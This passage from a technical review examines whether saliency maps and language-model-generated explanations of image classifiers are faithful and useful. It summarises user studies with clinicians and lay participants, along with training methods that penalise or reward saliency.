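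The repeated run is necessary because language models can give different answers to the same prompt, even at settings meant to prevent it. Comparing the regions and signs in the texts is also better than comparing their wording, because texts from one system share many stock phrases, whatever they describe. When Wojciechowski and colleagues compared explanations of pictures from different classes, the BLEU score was 26, against 41 for explanations of the same picture with and without slight noise.

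Suppose the beak is bright on the original map and dark on the replacement in each of 100 pictures. If 90 of the texts generated with the original map mention the beak, and 80 of those generated with the replacement do, changing the map has made a difference of only 10 percentage points. Most of the mentions must then come from the photograph, the label or the language model's general knowledge. Repeating the test without the photograph, and then with a neutral label such as "class 17", would help to separate these influences.

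The replacement map has to differ from the original. Two classes can depend on the same part of a picture, and some attribution methods draw the outline of the bird even when the weights are random. In either case, an unchanged text would correctly describe an unchanged map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, calls randomisation tests of maps necessary but not sufficient. The same is true of this test of the text, because a language model that picked regions at random would also produce a different text each time.

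Saving the map, the record and the text from every run makes it possible to tell which step failed. If randomising the classifier's weights leaves the map unchanged, the attribution method is at fault. If the map changes but the record doesn't, perhaps because CLIP labels every bright region "bird", the fault is in the naming step. If the record changes but the text still cites the beak, the language model is producing reasons that don't come from the record. Even if the text follows every change, it is only as good as the map, which has to be tested separately.

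## What maps and texts do for the people who use them

Whether a faithful explanation is useful depends on what the reader is trying to do. A doctor may want to know whether a particular prediction is right, while an auditor may want to know what the classifier will do with the next picture. A developer may want to find out whether the classifier has learned a shortcut, a cue that goes with a label only by accident, like the tag on the horse photographs. Developers can also use explanations to train a better model. Researchers have tested maps on all of these tasks, but text mainly on judging whether a prediction is right.

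### Judging whether a prediction is right

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 online studies with 50 participants each. In one, participants saw a photograph of a bird with a Grad-CAM map for the classifier's prediction and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the map. Participants accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

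That gap is too small to be of much use. Suppose a classifier labels 70 out of 100 pictures correctly. Participants would accept about 51 of the 70 correct predictions and 20 of the 30 wrong ones, so 71.5% of the predictions they accepted would be right, compared with 70% if they accepted everything.

Kim and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias. But no group judged the predictions without a map, so the maps may have had little to do with the result. (With the names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for judging.) People may simply tend to say yes when asked whether a computer is right.

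In another task, which avoids this problem, participants saw four maps for the same photograph, each for a different species, and picked the one for the correct species. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier's prediction was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The maps therefore helped least when there was an error for people to find. On ImageNet pictures, the figures were 51.2% and 30.0%. Telling participants the true class of the picture lowered their accuracy slightly, possibly because they then chose the map that best covered the object.

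*HIVE* also covers classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored parts of training pictures, called prototypes. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* has people grade vague qualities on too fine a scale and hides values that these classifiers use. Neither objection matters much for the Grad-CAM result, because participants only picked one of four maps.

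### Adding a text

In *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026) asked people to identify dog breeds with help from an AI system. Each participant saw some predictions with a Grad-CAM map alone and others with a map and a narrative written by GPT-4o. The narratives made participants more confident, especially when the prediction was correct, but did not improve their overall accuracy. Participants were also more likely to accept a wrong prediction when it came with a narrative.

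In the most detailed study of this kind, *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students with training in reading chest X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the suggestion alone, with a Grad-CAM map, with a text, or with both.

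Across all the X-rays, the four conditions did not differ significantly in accuracy. But when the system's suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only the text were right less often than those who saw only the map (by 6.2 percentage points) or both (by 7.3). Text alone made people agree with the system more often overall, 67.3% of the time against an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. Agreeing more often improves accuracy when the system is right, so an overall average can hide the harm done when it is wrong.

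Three radiologists had also rated how much of the information in each explanation was medically correct. A text can describe a real shadow on the lung and still support the wrong diagnosis. When the system's suggestion was wrong but its text was in the more accurate half, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the system than without an explanation. Checking a text's claims against the picture would not remove the most misleading texts, because many of their claims are true.

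The combination of map and text did best when right suggestions came with accurate explanations and wrong ones with inaccurate explanations. In those cases, it raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation, 7.1 over text alone and 4.5 over the map alone. In the other cases, it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. A doctor can't know in advance which kind of case they have, since that depends on whether the suggestion is right.

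Participants could not tell which explanations helped them. They liked text best and maps least, and they estimated that the system was 17% less accurate with maps than with text, although the same classifier made all the predictions. They also took longer with text, averaging about 43 seconds per X-ray, compared with 36 seconds without an explanation.

The two studies found different effects from adding text to a map. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians did about as well with the map and text as with the map alone, but people identifying dogs did worse with both. This may be because the clinicians could check the text against the X-ray, while people who can't tell two breeds apart have little to check a description against. The texts also came from different sources. Kayser and colleagues used a model that had learned from sentences in radiology reports and received the predicted finding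 as input, so it could write like a radiologist regardless of what the classifier had relied on. Neither study examined text written from a tested evidence record, and Kayser and colleagues' result may not hold for such text.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) also reports that good text did not lead to better decisions, but its evidence is less direct. The experiments used time-series forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, not images, and the judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, not people. Over five experiments and 2,730 judgements, texts that scored well for quality never improved the judges' accuracy, and in one experiment they made the judges worse at recognising forecasts based on unusual inputs. A control with uninformative text suggested that the presence of text, not its content, raised the judges' confidence.

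The first of the five experiments is a poor test of usefulness. The judges had to say which of four ranges each forecast's error fell into. They were right 41.7% of the time with SHAP values and error statistics, and 39.2% when they also had the text. But 29 of the 60 errors fell into the same range, so always choosing that range would have been right 48% of the time. If the judges could not do the task with any of the information, the experiment can't show whether the text helped. The effect of adding the text on confidence in this experiment was also small, from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5, and not statistically significant.

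### Predicting what the classifier will do

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answers, including its mistakes. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online to test this, and 723 passed the screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's labels and maps, then guessed its labels for seven new pictures without maps. Hiding the maps during the test matters because a map can reveal the label without helping anyone understand how the classifier works.

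One group studied the pictures without maps. Another saw maps, unrelated to the classifier, of the areas that naturally attract the eye. The table shows the average share of correct guesses over the three tests.

| Maps during study | Huskies and wolves | Leaves of two plant families | Kit foxes and red foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Eye-catching areas | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
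| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

The best kind of map depended on the size of the evidence. The husky and wolf classifier relied on backgrounds such as snow and grass, and Grad-CAM helped most there, presumably because a blurry patch over the snow is enough to reveal the rule. For the leaves, the evidence was in details such as veins and edges. The finer gradient and SmoothGrad maps gave statistically clear improvements, but Grad-CAM's improvement was not statistically clear.

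None of the methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because the maps show only where the evidence is, and highlighting the ears of both foxes doesn't explain why the classifier labelled them differently. They tested this idea by measuring how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that the maps helped less when the regions were more alike. This fits their explanation, but they had only three tasks, and some other difference between the tasks could be responsible. The deletion score did not predict which maps would be useful.

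The fox task would be a good test for text that names features, such as TextCAM's. Such text may well not help people predict what the classifier will do. In the study by Feldhus and colleagues, it had no consistent advantage over heatmaps.

Comparing maps by eye is also hard. *HIVE* tests BagNet, a classifier that produces a heatmap for every class, adds up the values in each and chooses the class with the highest total. Participants saw four of these heatmaps and had to pick the one with the most evidence. They identified the classifier's choice for 50.4% of the birds it classified correctly and 30.0% of those it got wrong, where guessing would give 25%. BagNet's heatmaps are faithful by design, but people evidently can't add up colours accurately. A program could give them the four totals instead.

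### Finding a shortcut

The most impressive results with maps have come from searches for shortcuts. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, found the tag on the horse photographs. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported in 2021 that systems for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on shortcuts instead of signs of the disease, and that systems that had seemed accurate failed at new hospitals.

Several things helped the researchers find the tag. They grouped the maps of all the horse pictures instead of checking a few. Only about a fifth of the pictures had tags, so someone who checked three at random would have had about an even chance of seeing none. The tag was also small, visible and far from the horse, so a bright spot in the corner looked suspicious. The researchers confirmed the tag's effect by running the classifier on altered pictures.

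Some shortcuts have no such location. For example, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a hip-fracture classifier that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner probably affects the whole image, so a heatmap is unlikely to reveal this shortcut. Testing the classifier at a hospital with different equipment might, just as failure at new hospitals revealed the shortcuts in the COVID-19 systems. A drop in accuracy doesn't identify the shortcut, but it gives people a reason to look for one.

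A saliency map can highlight a tag that the classifier doesn't use. Adebayo and colleagues trained pairs of models, one that relied on a planted tag and one that ignored it, and compared each model's maps of tagged pictures with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Gradient maps of dog photographs were slightly closer to the ideal for the model that ignored the tag (average similarity 0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71). Running both models again on the same pictures without the tag would have distinguished them.

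The same study tested whether people could spot a defective model. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV's concept scores or the most influential training pictures, and others saw only predictions. One group received a warning about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings:

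| Explanation | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model. Without a warning, people with SmoothGrad or TCAV still rated it a point lower than the sound model, while people without explanations rated the two the same. The explanations may have raised some doubt about the shortcut model among people who weren't warned, but not enough to make them reject it.

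TCAV tests only concepts that someone has chosen, so it is most useful to people who already suspect that a particular concept matters. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and offers a way to compare different kinds of explanation on this task. Even if an explanation contains enough information to reveal a shortcut, a person still has to notice it.

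These experiments did not test generated text. Such text could easily hide a shortcut like the tag, because language models tend to correct reasons that sound wrong.

### Using explanations in training

Once a map has revealed a problem, the simplest remedy is to change the training data. Selvaraju and colleagues did this by adding female doctors and male nurses to their training pictures. Their map only helped to diagnose the problem, and a separate accuracy test measured the improvement.

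Another approach makes the map part of the training itself. In 2017, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed training models to be "right for the right reasons" by constraining their explanations. In a simple version, people mark the pixels that the classifier should not use, and training minimises

$$\text{loss} = \text{label error} + \lambda \sum_i \left( A_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} \right)^2$$

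where $A_i$ is 1 for a marked pixel and 0 for any other, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty. If the classifier's score is sensitive to a marked pixel, the loss goes up. Luengo and Herrera (2024), in *X-SHIELD*, point out that such methods need people to label the explanations as well as the classes, which is difficult and slow.

The penalty can also improve the map without removing the shortcut. Suppose the horse score includes a term equal to $t$, the strength of the tag, which runs from 0 to 1. For a clear tag, $t = 1$, so the term adds one point to the score and its derivative is 1. Training could replace this term with $\min(1, 2t)$, which still adds one point when $t = 1$ but has a derivative of 0 there, so the penalty disappears. The gradient map no longer highlights the tag, but removing the tag still lowers the horse score by a full point. This is the same saturation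 problem as before, but here the penalty pushes training toward it.

X-SHIELD avoids the need for human labels. During training, it computes a gradient map, hides the parts of the picture with the lowest importance and compares the classifier's predictions before and after:

$$\text{loss} = \text{label error} + D_{\text{KL}}\left( f(x),\ f(\tilde{x}) \right)$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the picture with those parts hidden, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the predicted probabilities change. The classifier learns to give the same answer without the less important parts. *From opaque to accountable* (EIN Presswire, 2026), a promotional press release, reports that this training improved accuracy in 13 of 14 configurations across seven image collections and took about 31% longer. It also reports more stable explanations and describes the model as becoming more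 honest about its decisions.

That last claim is too strong, because X-SHIELD hides the parts of a picture that already matter least to the classifier, which does not discourage it from using a strong shortcut. If the tag ranks highest on a horse picture, it stays visible while parts of the background, and perhaps of the horse, are hidden. The penalty then rewards a classifier that can recognise the class from the tag and a few other details. The map might become cleaner and more stable because the classifier relies on the tag even more. More accurate predictions on ordinary test pictures would not rule this out, since those pictures may have the same tags.

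Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, apply the idea to vision-language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. People had drawn boxes around the part of each picture that was needed to answer a question. For every question, the model generates eight responses, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A response earns a reward for a correct answer, another for the right format, and a third for its map:

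$$\text{map reward} = \frac{\text{saliency inside the box}}{\text{saliency in the whole picture}}$$

The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 8,080 questions. Adding the map reward to the training raised the larger model's average score on nine sets of questions about pictures by 1.5 points. When the researchers used the map reward without rewarding correct answers, the average was only 0.6 points below the full method. These results suggest that the map reward improved the model's answers as well as changing how its maps looked.

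The evidence for better explanations is weaker. On test questions, the average share of saliency inside the box rose from 19.3% to 30.1%, but the training directly rewarded this share. Training without the map reward raised it to 25.3%, more than half of the increase. After the full training, about 70% of the saliency was still outside the box.

Gong and colleagues' map method performed well on the deletion and insertion tests of faithfulness. But they ran those tests on the original 3-billion-parameter model, and a map that was faithful before training may not be faithful afterwards. Their method counts only the direct contribution of each patch token to the answer and ignores negative contributions. The model could therefore get a higher reward by passing background information through tokens inside the box, while relying on the background as much as before.

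A better test would cover the boxed region, then a region of the same size elsewhere, and measure how much each affects the model's answers before and after training. If training has changed what the model relies on, covering the box should affect its answers more than before, and covering the other region should affect them less. Rewarding a second copy of the model for saliency in randomly placed boxes would show how much of the 1.5-point gain depends on people having marked the right place.
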